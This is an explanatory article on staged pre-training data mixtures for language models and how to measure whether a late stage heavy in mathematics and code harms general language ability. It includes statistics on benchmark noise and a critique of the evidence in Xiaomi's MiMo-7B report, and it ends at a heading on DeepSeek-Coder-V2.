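# Raising the share of mathematics and code late in language-model pre-training, and what happens to general language ability

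## What a staged data mixture is

A staged data mixture is a plan for training a language model in which the proportions of different kinds of text change part-way through the run. The developer starts with a broad selection, mostly web pages, and later raises the share of mathematics and code. The increase is sometimes mild, but it can take the two together from a minority of the training text to about 70% of it. The practice is now common. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists sixteen well-known models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, whose developers used a late stage of training to strengthen particular skills.

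### Pre-training

Pre-training is the first and longest part of building a language model. The developer gathers a large body of text and splits it into tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. At each position in the text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0, so lower is better. For each batch of text, an algorithm averages the loss and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) in the direction that reduces it. The model Beam, from the developer Reflection, processed 23.8 trillion tokens in this way, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

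Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then makes the model useful to ordinary people. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model's own attempts when they pass some check. A base model that has gone through either is a post-trained model, and every well-known chatbot is one. The developer chooses the data mixture before post-training, so its effects show up first in the base model.

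### Domains and sampling weights

Developers sort pre-training text into domains, such as web pages, books, code and mathematics. The boundaries are partly a matter of taste. Reflection's breakdown of Beam's data has a row for code and a row for STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) but none for mathematics alone, so it shows only that mathematics and code together make up between 35% and 59% of the data.

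A mixture is the set of proportions in which the run draws tokens from the domains, and the developer sets it with sampling weights. In the simplest scheme, a program picks a domain at random for each new piece of text, with the weights as the odds, and takes the next unused document from that domain. Nothing ties the weights to how much text exists. When a domain runs out, the program starts it again from the top. One full pass is an epoch, and the arithmetic is short:

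epochs = weight × tokens in the run ÷ tokens available in the domain

Reflection had 3.65 trillion distinct tokens of code and gave code a weight of 35.5%, so Beam's run went through the code 2.3 times on average. Web text in languages other than English had a weight of 5%, which came to 0.7 of a pass, so a good part of it never entered the run.

A small domain's weight in the mixture can be much larger than its share of the available data. *Maximize Your Data's Potential* (Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024), a study largely from NVIDIA, drew on a collection of about 10 trillion tokens, of which 161.5 billion, or 1.6%, were mathematics. In the second part of the study's best run, mathematics had a weight of 24%.

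### Stages and the specialised share

A stage is a stretch of pre-training during which the data mixture stays the same. The specialised share is the fraction of a stage's tokens that are mathematics or code, and the rest are general text. The cumulative share is the same fraction calculated over all tokens in the run so far.

Suppose a developer has 8 billion tokens of general text, 2 billion tokens of mathematics and code, and enough compute for a run of 10 billion tokens. The first stage uses 8 billion tokens and the second uses 2 billion.

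| Schedule | Specialised share, stage 1 | Specialised share, stage 2 | Mathematics and code in the whole run | Cumulative share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 20% (1.6 billion) | 20% (0.4 billion) | 2.0 billion | 20% |
| Held back | 10% (0.8 billion) | 60% (1.2 billion) | 2.0 billion | 20% |
| Added on top | 20% (1.6 billion) | 60% (1.2 billion) | 2.8 billion | 28% |

The first two schedules use the same documents once each and differ only in order. The third also reaches 60% mathematics and code at the end, but the developer did not lower the early share to compensate. That run therefore repeats 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics and code and leaves out 0.8 billion tokens of general text. If the third model does better at algebra or worse at history than the first, the cause could be order or quantity.

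### The learning rate

The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each training step. The algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the change in loss for each weight, and subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from the weights. Real optimisers add refinements to this. A lower rate moves the weights more slowly but lets them settle into good values that a higher rate would overshoot.

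Developers therefore vary the rate over the run. A common schedule, which Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) named warmup-stable-decay in *MiniCPM*, has three phases. The rate rises linearly from zero to its maximum during a short warm-up, stays there for most of the run, and falls during a final decay. In tests on a tiny model of 36 million weights, the loss dropped steeply once the rate began to fall. Decaying over the last 10% of the tokens was enough to get the full benefit, but 2.5% was too short.

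Hu and colleagues also tracked how far the weights moved in a larger model. The weights moved most during the constant phase, when the loss was barely improving. They moved less during the decay, but the loss fell faster. Gradients from a third model showed that successive steps mostly pointed the same way once the decay had begun. A reasonable interpretation is that the weights bounce from side to side across a valley while the learning rate is high, then move down to the valley floor when the rate drops.

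The mixture and the learning rate are separate settings, but developers often change them together. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 6.4 trillion tokens of general material, nearly all at a constant learning rate, and then on 1.4 trillion tokens of harder, more strictly filtered text as the rate fell. When both settings change together, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

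### Mid-training and continued pre-training

Mid-training is a short final stage on selected high-quality data, usually with a falling learning rate. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, places this stage between pre-training and post-training and also calls it annealing. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), for example, the developers restarted training after the main run, using mixtures built for particular domains and lowering the learning rate linearly to zero. Beam's main mid-training stage used 850 billion tokens, under 4% as many as its main run, with 45% for coding skills and 30% for STEM. Tu and colleagues distinguish mid-training from post-training by its training objective, which is still next-token prediction.

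Continued pre-training usually means training a finished model further. Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, writes that the model often comes from another organisation, and gives the example of Cursor, a maker of coding tools, which trained Kimi-K2.5 further on a code-heavy mixture to produce Composer 2. Mid-training, by contrast, is a step that the original developer planned. Tu and colleagues write that mid-training keeps some of the earlier data in the mixture and continues from the earlier learning rate, while continued pre-training may do neither and so risks weakening the model's general abilities.

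In practice, the names for these stages overlap. *ZGCM-1* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter open model in a general stage of 0.99 trillion tokens, then a second stage of 3.20 trillion with more code and mathematics. It describes the mid-training that followed, on 0.6 trillion tokens, as "capability-oriented continued pre-training". In *Olmo 3* (2025), mid-training is stage 2.

*DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is the most important case here, and it is hard to classify. Zhu, Guo and colleagues took a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) of the general model DeepSeek-V2 after 4.2 trillion tokens, and trained it for 6 trillion more at 60% code, 10% mathematics and 30% natural language. They call this continued pre-training, but it looks a lot like a two-stage mixture with an early switch, because the checkpoint was an intermediate one and the new stage was longer than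 everything before it. Since labels are a poor guide, it is safer to compare the number of tokens before and after the switch, and the specialised share on each side.

### Why developers put mathematics and code late

The simplest reason to stage a mixture is that some data is scarce. Feng and colleagues had 161.5 billion tokens of mathematics. If a developer wanted mathematics to fill a quarter of a 15-trillion-token run, training would need about 23 passes over that dataset. Filling a quarter of only the last 30% of the run would take about seven. Hu and colleagues raise a related worry about runs with no fixed end. If a small, good dataset is in the mixture from the start, it repeats for as long as training continues, and they suspect that the repetition does harm. Ordinary web text is plentiful enough to avoid the problem.

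Developers also believe that late data counts for more. Feng and colleagues tested this directly by training two 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, with the same overall weight for every dataset. One run took the data in random order, while the other kept most of the mathematics, along with other high-quality text, for the last 40% of training. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the random-order model scored 30.9% and the two-phase model 40.3%. Programming scores rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects, the scores were 56.5% and 56.3%, a difference too small to mean much. However, the late phase was 44% mathematics and code, well short of 70%.

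The MiniCPM experiments provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Hu and colleagues ran the decay of a 2.4-billion-parameter model twice, once on ordinary pre-training text and once with high-quality text and instruction data mixed in, then gave both versions the same instruction tuning. The added data raised GSM8K from 27.7% to 42.3% and MMLU from 44.6% to 50.9%. In a smaller 1.2-billion-parameter model, MMLU also rose, but GSM8K fell from 34.2% to 31.8%. Neither experiment included a version with the added data spread evenly through the whole run, so the gains show that the data helped during the decay, but not whether it would have helped as much earlier.

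Changing the mixture late also has a practical purpose, because the late data comes just before post-training. Tu and colleagues describe mid-training as a warm-up for post-training, in which the model is trained on worked reasoning and instructions before the developer starts reinforcement learning on them.

### Forgetting, and the claim about 70%

Raising the share of mathematics and code may cause forgetting, in which a model loses an ability, or its loss on a domain rises, because later training contains less of that domain. The model uses the same weights for poetry and Python. When most of each batch is Python, the weight updates mainly improve Python, and only the remaining general text can correct updates that harm other abilities. Wolfe describes a study of continued pre-training in which longer training kept improving results in the target domain while scores on general benchmarks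 fell. Merging the weights of an earlier checkpoint with those of a later one reversed much of the decline. The usual precaution is to keep some of the earlier kind of data in the mixture. Reflection reserved 10% of Beam's main mid-training stage for high-quality pre-training data, specifically for recall, and Zhu and colleagues kept 30% natural language.

*MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on its small reasoning model MiMo-7B, claims that general language ability survives a training stage in which about 70% of the tokens are mathematics and code. It says the developers expected to sharpen specialised skills "without compromising general language abilities" and cites Zhu and colleagues in support. General language ability here means performance on everything except mathematics and programming, such as recalling facts, commonsense, reading, exam questions, other languages and open-ended writing.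 The claim can be understood in two ways. In the weak sense, the model scores no worse on general tasks after the stage than it did before. In the strong sense, it scores no worse than it would have if the developer had trained it on the same number of tokens from the old mixture. A model can easily meet the weak standard but not the strong one, because trillions more tokens of ordinary text would also have improved it.

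## Choosing tests of general language ability

A developer needs several kinds of test to tell whether a training stage heavy in mathematics and code has harmed a model's general language ability, because the same data can improve one ability and damage another. The usual tests fall into six groups. The sample questions below imitate the style of each group but do not come from the tests.

| Group | Common tests | Sample question |
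|---|---|---|
| Closed-book facts | TriviaQA, NaturalQuestions | Which river runs through Budapest? |
| Commonsense completion | HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande | To stop a door squeaking, put oil on: the hinges / the doorbell |
| Reading | DROP, RACE | "The Hawks led 14–3 at half-time and won 24–17." How many points did the Hawks score after half-time? |
| Exams | MMLU, AGIEval, C-Eval | If the price of coffee rises, demand for tea will most likely: (A) rise (B) fall (C) stay the same (D) vanish |
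| Mixed reasoning | BBH | Ana has a red ball, Ben a blue one and Cal a green one. Ana swaps with Ben, then Ben swaps with Cal. Who has the red ball? |
| Open-ended writing | Arena-Hard, MT-Bench | Write a polite email asking a landlord to repair the heating before the weekend. |

A model has to answer closed-book questions from its weights, because the prompt contains no text with the answer. Reading tests supply a passage that contains the answer, though DROP often requires some counting or subtraction as well. C-Eval consists of exam questions in Chinese. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a mixture of logic puzzles, word problems and language tasks, and models usually write out their reasoning before answering.

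Arena-Hard and MT-Bench have no simple answer key. Another language model grades the responses or picks the better of two, so these tests only suit post-trained models. Both contain some coding and mathematics, which make up two of MT-Bench's eight categories. To measure general ability, a developer should leave those questions out of the average.

*Olmo 3* collected 23,000 scores from 70 open-weight models, grouped the tests that ranked those models in a similar order, and then moved a few tests by hand so that each group had one format. The exam questions ended up in two groups, one for STEM and one for everything else. The group for written answers combines NaturalQuestions, DROP, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. That group is too broad for judging a late mixture, because better reading could cancel out worse factual recall in the average.

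### Why an exam score can rise while factual recall falls

MMLU covers 57 subjects, and about a third of them are in science, engineering or mathematics. A model that learns more algebra and physics will score higher on those questions even if it forgets some history. MMLU is also multiple choice, so the model only has to recognise the right answer and can use reasoning to rule out some of the wrong ones, whereas in TriviaQA it has to produce the answer itself.

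Small changes in training data can raise scores on one group of tests while lowering them on another. Olmo 3's developers trained one copy of a checkpoint on 10 billion tokens of web text and another on a mixture in which half the tokens were Reddit discussions rewritten as multiple-choice questions. The second copy scored higher on MMLU (58.8% against 55.6%) but lower on average on written-answer tests (52.5% against 53.4%). In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of web text by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens of each. The model trained on educational pages did better on MMLU (37.5% against 35.5%), while the one trained on broader, more conversational pages did better on the commonsense tests HellaSwag (62.3% against 60.1%) and CommonsenseQA (40.1% against 36.2%).

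MMLU is more informative when divided by subject. In a 100-billion-token run, Olmo 3's developers filled the late mixture with mathematics, code and worked reasoning, kept some web text and left out question-answering and instruction data. Scores were lower than with their final mixture by 3.9 points on the STEM exam group, 7.8 on the other exams and 7.2 on written answers. A developer who looked only at STEM questions would therefore have seen about half the loss on the other exams. The missing question-answering data probably explains part of the drop, so the result does not isolate the effect of mathematics and code.

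BBH has a similar problem, since practice in mathematics and code may teach the step-by-step tracking that many of its puzzles need. Marin, a project that trains language models in the open and publishes its working notes, ran two versions of the last training stage of a 32-billion-parameter model. Both started from the same checkpoint and used 1.07 trillion tokens. Dedicated mathematics datasets made up about 5% of the first mixture and 15% of the second, which also gained extra Python part-way through. BBH rose from 55.2% to 59.6%, while HellaSwag and PIQA changed by 0.3 points or less. Marin also improved its shuffling between the two runs, so the mathematics and code may not explain the whole gain. Even so, a higher BBH score after a specialised stage is weak evidence that the model has kept its general knowledge. A loss is most likely to show in tests of closed-book facts and commonsense.

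### Loss on held-out general text

A second measure is the model's loss on general text that the developer has set aside and never trained on. Researchers often express this in bits per byte, the total loss in bits divided by the text's length in bytes, so that they can compare models with different tokenisers. Every token contributes, so the measure is much less noisy than accuracy on a few hundred questions. It also reflects gradual change, because loss improves as soon as the right answer becomes a little more likely, while accuracy on a question stays at zero until the right answer becomes more likely than the wrong ones.

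Some evidence suggests that loss is a good guide to test scores. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models differed in size and in the method used to stretch a limited dataset, yet their test results fell on one curve when plotted against held-out loss. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found a looser relationship among models of 150 million parameters. Every method that beat the baseline's loss also beat its average accuracy of 41.0%, but the methods ranked differently by loss than by accuracy.

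The link between pre-training loss and test accuracy weakens when the data mixture changes. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) compared 510-million-parameter models trained on different mixtures. Loss on the text of test questions and answers correlated strongly with accuracy on other tests. Average loss on the pre-training domains correlated much less. Among those domains, loss on two collections of ordinary web pages correlated best.

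The notes on Marin's 8-billion-parameter model suggest that loss on held-out text can be a poor guide to task scores. In short trials, Marin raised the share of sources such as scientific papers and Wikipedia. Loss fell on held-out text of the same kinds, but task scores were worse than in a control run on the old mixture. The developers think this happened because models learn to follow the examples in a prompt from lists of questions and answers, which are common on ordinary web pages but rare in papers. In the main run, loss on a standard collection of web text jumped when Marin switched to a higher-quality late mixture, yet the model scored 65.3% on MMLU, above OLMo 2 7B's 63.9%.

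Formatting can also distort loss. Earlier in the same run, loss rose on several held-out collections, including social media posts, because those texts ended with a space and Marin's training texts did not. A developer should therefore prepare the held-out text in the same way as the training text, and use several sources, such as web pages, fiction, encyclopedias and conversation. If loss rises on all of them relative to a control run, the model is probably forgetting. If it rises on only one, the developer should check formatting first. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark that measures loss by domain, warns against optimising for the domains whose loss correlates with a favourite test, because the relationship changes with the training mixture.

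### How large a difference has to be

A test is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, so a score has a margin of error. If a model answers a fraction p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

MMLU has 14,042 test questions. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 14,042), or 0.4 percentage points. GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, has 198, and at 35% the standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 198), or 3.4 points. The true score will usually lie within two standard errors of the measured one, which for GPQA-Diamond means roughly 28% to 42%.

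If two models' scores have independent errors of similar size, the standard error of the difference between them is about √2 times that of either score. The gap therefore has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of one score before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

| Test | Questions | Accuracy assumed | Standard error of one score | Smallest gap that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
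| MMLU | 14,042 | 70% | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 80% | 0.9 points | 2.6 points |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 75% | 1.2 points | 3.4 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 35% | 3.4 points | 9.6 points |

A developer can measure the gap between two models more precisely by comparing their answers to the same questions one by one, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Suppose one model gets 15 GPQA-Diamond questions right that the other gets wrong, and the reverse happens on 3 questions. The gap is 12 questions, or 6.1 points. Only the 18 questions on which they disagree add noise, so the standard error of the gap is about √18 ÷ 198, or 2.1 points. The gap is nearly three standard errors, although by the table above it would be too small to distinguish from noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that paired comparisons in controlled experiments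 can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired ones can. Paired comparisons require each model's individual answers, which published reports rarely include.

Miller also warns that questions often come in related groups. DROP and RACE have several questions on each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all, so the formula makes the score look more precise than it is.

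The formula also leaves out randomness in training. The Olmo 3 developers ran the same late stage twice on their 32-billion-parameter model with different random seeds, then merged the two resulting models. On the mathematics group, the merged model beat one run by 2.9 points and the other by 1.6, so the seed alone made a 1.3-point difference. And with twenty tests, about one will show a gap of two standard errors or more even if the two mixtures are equally good.

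A small test can easily miss a real loss of general ability. A 2-point difference in scores on GPQA-Diamond is compatible with no change and also with a fall of 10 points. A developer who claims that nothing was lost has to choose a tolerance in advance, such as one point, and show that the margin of error excludes any larger fall. Only large tests, or several tests combined, are precise enough for that.

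### The control run

Testing the strong form of the claim, that the model is no worse than it would have been on the old mixture, requires a second run. The developer trains two copies of the checkpoint saved at the switch, one on the new mixture and one on the old, with the same number of tokens, batch size and learning-rate schedule. Matching the schedule is especially important because scores usually rise as the learning rate falls. A model that has finished its learning-rate decay will therefore look better than a control run still at a high rate, regardless of their training data.

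Full-length control runs are expensive. SmolLM2 cost about $250,000 in computing, and Ben Allal and colleagues adjusted its data mixture during the run because they could not afford to repeat it. Olmo 3's developers cut the cost by using shorter runs. They tested each candidate dataset by training on 5 billion of its tokens mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and the control run used 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Promising datasets went into combined trials of 100 billion tokens. However, the published gains for the mathematics datasets, such as 27.4 points on GSM8K for one of them, are measured against the checkpoint before the trial instead of the control, so they include any gain that the same amount of training on web text alone would have produced.

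One checkpoint per run is not enough to compare two runs, because scores fluctuate between checkpoints, especially at a high learning rate. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, estimate this noise from the spread of scores across a model's last five checkpoints. A developer can measure this spread for both runs and check whether the gap between their scores is larger than the spread within each.

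The models should also be compared after post-training, because gains in the base model do not always persist. Between the first and third versions of Olmo 3's late mixture, the base model's average score rose by 1.0 point, but by only 0.1 after the same quick instruction tuning. Between the third and fifth versions, the gains were 2.4 points before tuning and 2.0 after. Marin's 8-billion-parameter model did well as a base model but responded poorly to instruction tuning. Its developers suspected that they had stopped lowering the learning rate too early, and lowering it further did improve performance after tuning.

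Many reports compare the finished model with another company's model of similar size instead of with a control run. This comparison can show that the model is competitive or that it has a serious problem. It cannot isolate the effect of the specialised stage, because the other model also had different web text, a different number of tokens and different training settings. A model can match the other on commonsense tests and still score three points lower than it would have if training had continued on the old mixture.

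Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, describe Soofi S, which copies the architecture of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano but has more German in its training data. They attribute the differences between the two models to the data. Soofi S scored 1.1 points higher than Nemotron 3 Nano on the STEM part of MMLU and 1.3 points lower on both NaturalQuestions and HellaSwag. The shared architecture rules out one explanation for these gaps, but the two organisations' training runs differ in much more than their data mixtures, and any of those differences could have caused gaps this small.

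Scores from different reports are even harder to compare. The Olmo 3 report gives a HellaSwag score of 84.8% for its 32-billion-parameter base model, but Droste and colleagues measured 63.3%. Qwen2.5-7B scores 70.4% on BBH in the *MiMo* report and 54.7% in Olmo 3's. Both BBH scores may be correct, since the reports use different prompts, example questions and scoring rules. A developer who can only compare against other models should at least run every model through the same evaluation program.

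Identical settings can still favour one model if training has changed how it answers. Droste and colleagues' program at first cut off answers after 1,024 tokens or at the first blank line. Models that had learned to write long solutions could not finish them, and Soofi S scored 9.8% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. With a longer limit and no stopping at blank lines, it scored 79.4%. A model that writes longer answers after a reasoning-heavy stage could score too low on BBH for the same reason.

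### Multiple choice against completion

Most of the commonsense and exam tests list possible answers to each question, and there are two main ways to present them to a base model. In the completion format, the prompt contains only the question. The evaluation program calculates the probability the model gives each answer as the next text, and counts the question as correct if the right answer scores highest. Each additional token lowers an answer's total probability, so the program usually divides the log-probability by the answer's length. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt also lists the answers with letters, and the program compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". This format requires the model to understand lettered options, which small models often have not learned to do.

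The choice of evaluation settings can reverse a conclusion about training data. Qian and colleagues tested six Norwegian models of 2 billion parameters, trained on different text collections, under two sets of settings. One set used completion and the other multiple choice, and the two also normalised and averaged scores differently. Twelve of the fifteen pairs of models changed order, and the text collection that ranked first under one set ranked last under the other.

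In their wider comparison, Qian and colleagues looked for settings in which scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked models consistently. Completion did better than the alternatives in 76% of direct comparisons on the small models. That share fell to 61% on three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where multiple choice became much more useful. They recommend giving the model five worked examples, using several wordings of the prompt, and reassessing the format as models grow.

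Scores differ even more between written-answer and multiple-choice tests. Olmo 3's developers converted some of their written-answer tests into multiple choice, and their 32-billion-parameter model scored 49.0% on NaturalQuestions when it had to write the answer and 78.0% when it could choose. Qwen2.5 32B was 12 points behind OLMo 2 32B on the written version but 1.3 points ahead on the multiple-choice version. Qwen may have learned as many facts but be worse at recalling them without a list of options, or it may write its answers in a form that the scoring program rejects. Gemma 3 27B's results on CoQA, a conversational reading test, point to the second problem. It scored 12.4% on the written version and 95.8% on the multiple-choice version, although the passage contains the answers in both.

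Late mixtures often contain many multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so they may raise MMLU scores by teaching the format without teaching any of the subjects. Completion tests instead favour familiar wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) trained models on equivalent knowledge expressed in different ways, so that any gap between their scores would have to come from the measurement. After months of training on textbooks and code, a model may assign a lower probability to an informal answer, even if it has retained the knowledge that the answer is right.

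*2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes the common compromise of running both formats and keeping the higher score. This is fair to both small and large models, but it can hide that the control run's score came from one format and the new mixture's from the other, so a developer comparing them should report the scores from both formats. Scores are also hard to compare between a base model and its post-trained version when the test treats them differently, as *Global PIQA* (2025) does. This commonsense test in over 100 languages scores base models by completion and post-trained models by the answers they generate.

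### Benchmark-like data in late mixtures

Late mixtures may also contain material that developers made from the tests. Most tests have a training split, whose questions are published for practice, and a separate test split for scoring. Droste and colleagues included paraphrased training splits of 25 standard tests, in English and German, in the annealing phase of Soofi S, the second of three phases. They compare this with Olmo 3, whose late mixture contained both practice problems that its developers generated from the MATH benchmark's training questions and Flan, a collection of instruction data built largely from existing tests.

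Training on a benchmark's training split is legitimate, but it makes the score harder to interpret. A gain may come from practice on that kind of question and may not extend to other uses of the same skill. Soofi S's paraphrased questions made up only about 0.05% of the data prepared for the phase, or 3.3 billion tokens. Even that small share could offset some of the damage that a specialised stage does to commonsense or exam scores, and make a mixture that weakens general ability look harmless.

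Test questions can also get into the training data by accident. GPQA has no training split, but its only file carries the default label "train", so Droste and colleagues' program collected the test questions as training data. The GPQA-Diamond score rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during the annealing phase, and the developers didn't notice a problem because the rise was gradual and other test scores were improving at a similar pace. Outsiders found the questions in the published data. The rise was more than twice the standard error of the difference, so it would have counted as statistically significant.

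Contamination does not always raise scores. The first data mixture that Marin used late in pre-training its 32-billion-parameter model contained GSM8K's test questions, yet under one standard prompt the model scored about 22 points below the weakest other model in the comparison. The leaked copies lacked the calculation marks used in the prompt's examples, and this mismatch seems to have lowered its score. The model scored reasonably under another prompt.

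Olmo 3's developers searched their late training data for examples from any split of the tests they used and removed the matches, including over 60,000 DROP training examples. Compared with a run on the uncleaned data, scores on the reading tests DROP and SQuAD fell substantially, while GSM8K improved slightly. The developers also did not use four tests, including BBH, for any decision before release. A developer judging a specialised stage can also include the same amount of benchmark-like data in the control run as in the new mixture, or remove it from both, so that any remaining gap comes from the mathematics and code.

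Outsiders usually cannot tell from the model alone whether a late mixture contained the tests. In *OLMo-Detect*, the best of 18 methods for recognising training text scored 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Curated mathematics such as GSM8K was easier to detect than other kinds of text, but readers still depend on the developer to publish the mixture.

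## Judging the evidence that a 70% share does no harm

Xiaomi cites a single source, DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-Coder-V2, for its claim that MiMo-7B would keep its general ability through the 70% stage. Only the DeepSeek report contains relevant measurements. DeepSeek did not publish a true control run, but its comparison comes fairly close to one. In that comparison, exam scores held steady, reasoning improved and recall of facts got worse.

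### Xiaomi's three mixtures

*MiMo* describes the data for MiMo-7B, Xiaomi's 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on about 25 trillion tokens. Stage 1 used web pages, academic papers, books, code and some synthetic text (text written by other models). The developers cut back advertisements, news, job postings and pages with little knowledge or reasoning, and gave extra weight to good material from professional fields. They do not give a specialised share for this stage.

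In stage 2 they started from this selection but raised mathematics and code to about 70% of the tokens. In stage 3 they added synthetic answers to mathematics, code and creative-writing questions, at about 10% of the tokens, and quadrupled the context length. They probably kept most of the stage 2 mixture alongside those answers, though they do not give the full proportions.

The claim about general ability in stage 2 is only a forecast. The developers publish scores for the finished base model, but not for the model at the end of stage 1 or for a control run on the stage 1 mixture. Readers therefore cannot check even the weaker claim that the model was no worse after stage 2 than before it. The developers mention preliminary experiments on other choices, such as how many times synthetic reasoning data can repeat, so they may have tested the mixture and left the results out.

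### MiMo-7B against other base models

Xiaomi compares MiMo-7B with three base models of similar size from Meta, Google and Alibaba. The table below gives the general and Chinese scores in per cent. A dagger marks scores from Xiaomi's internal evaluation program.

| Group | Test | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | MiMo-7B | MiMo-7B minus Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reasoning | BBH | 64.2 | 69.4 | 70.4 | 75.2 | +4.8 |
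| Exams | MMLU | 65.3 | 71.2 | 74.2 | 71.2 | −3.0 |
| Exams | MMLU-Pro (harder) | 37.1 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 41.9 | −3.1 |
| Exams | MMLU-Redux (corrected) | 58.4† | 67.9 | 71.1 | 65.3 | −5.8 |
| Exams | AGIEval | 38.2† | 21.6† | 44.4 | 48.3 | +3.9 |
| Exams | GPQA-Diamond | 33.3 | 24.2 | 35.4 | 25.8 | −9.6 |
| Exams | SuperGPQA (graduate level) | 19.9† | 22.6† | 24.6† | 25.1 | +0.5 |
| Exams | ARC-Easy (school science) | 84.3 | 88.3 | 86.4 | 85.2 | −1.2 |
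| Exams | ARC-Challenge | 57.7 | 68.2 | 63.8 | 62.3 | −1.5 |
| Exams in Chinese | C-Eval | 52.2 | 57.0 | 81.8 | 68.7 | −13.1 |
| Exams in Chinese | CMMLU | 52.1 | 58.4 | 82.7 | 70.9 | −11.8 |
| Commonsense | HellaSwag | 82.0 | 81.9 | 80.4 | 80.0 | −0.4 |
| Commonsense | PIQA | 80.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 | 79.4 | +0.9 |
| Commonsense | WinoGrande | 60.5 | 73.9† | 75.9 | 78.0 | +2.1 |
| Reading | DROP | 59.5 | 67.9† | 61.5† | 69.2 | +7.7 |
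| Reading | RACE-High | 44.3 | 48.3 | 46.8 | 44.1 | −2.7 |
| Closed-book facts | TriviaQA | 70.6 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 60.8 | +0.8 |
| Closed-book facts | NaturalQuestions | 27.7 | 29.2 | 24.1 | 24.5 | +0.4 |

The developers conclude that MiMo-7B is better than models of its size in general knowledge and reasoning. It has the top score on five of the eighteen tests. Against Qwen2.5-7B, it is clearly ahead on BBH and DROP, level on HellaSwag and both closed-book fact tests, and behind on most exams. The gap on GPQA-Diamond is 19 questions out of 198, about the smallest difference that the test can distinguish from chance. The gaps on the Chinese exams are far too large to be due to chance.

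Whether the table seems to show a loss of factual recall in MiMo-7B depends on which model it is compared with. It shows no loss against Qwen2.5-7B, but on TriviaQA it is 15.7 points behind Gemma-2 9B and 9.8 behind Llama-3.1 8B. Readers can therefore find a comparison that supports them whether or not they expected forgetting.

### Why these gaps do not measure the mixture

The four models differ in much more than the share of mathematics and code late in training. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on at most 18 trillion tokens, while Xiaomi used about 25 trillion. Xiaomi also filtered its web text differently and trained MiMo-7B to predict more than one token ahead. The Chinese results probably reflect how much Chinese text each company used, a figure the Xiaomi report does not give. MiMo-7B is far behind Qwen2.5-7B on C-Eval but far ahead of the two American models, and adding mathematics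 and code late in training would not produce that pattern.

The mathematics and programming scores in the same comparison also show that the mixture explains little of the difference between the models. Qwen2.5-7B beat MiMo-7B on school word problems (80.2% against 75.2% on GSM8K) and on basic Python exercises (76.7% against 69.2% on MBPP). On competition problems, MiMo-7B did better, solving 32.9% of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination against 10.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. These gaps more likely arose because the two companies chose different kinds of mathematics and code. If the 70% stage had caused them, the extra mathematics and code would have made MiMo-7B worse at easy mathematics and easy code.

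Some of the scores also seem to come from different evaluation programs, although Xiaomi's developers write that all the models share the same evaluation settings. Five of Qwen2.5-7B's scores without a dagger, on BBH, WinoGrande and the three versions of MMLU, match to the decimal point the scores published by Qwen, the Alibaba team that built the model. Xiaomi probably copied them. Where Xiaomi ran its own program, its scores could differ from Qwen's by about five points for the same model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.3% on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, in Xiaomi's tests and 49.8% in Qwen's. Gemma-2 9B scored 73.9% on WinoGrande in Xiaomi's tests and 79.5% in Qwen's. MiMo-7B's lead on BBH is 4.8 points, so a change of evaluation program could account for all of it.

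Xiaomi's results after post-training are better, but they don't cover closed-book facts or commonsense, the abilities most at risk. MiMo-7B-RL, the final reasoning model, beat another 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on all five of Xiaomi's general tests, for example by 58.6% to 53.5% on MMLU-Pro. These tests cover hard exam questions, reading comprehension and instruction following.

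### The mixture behind DeepSeek-Coder-V2

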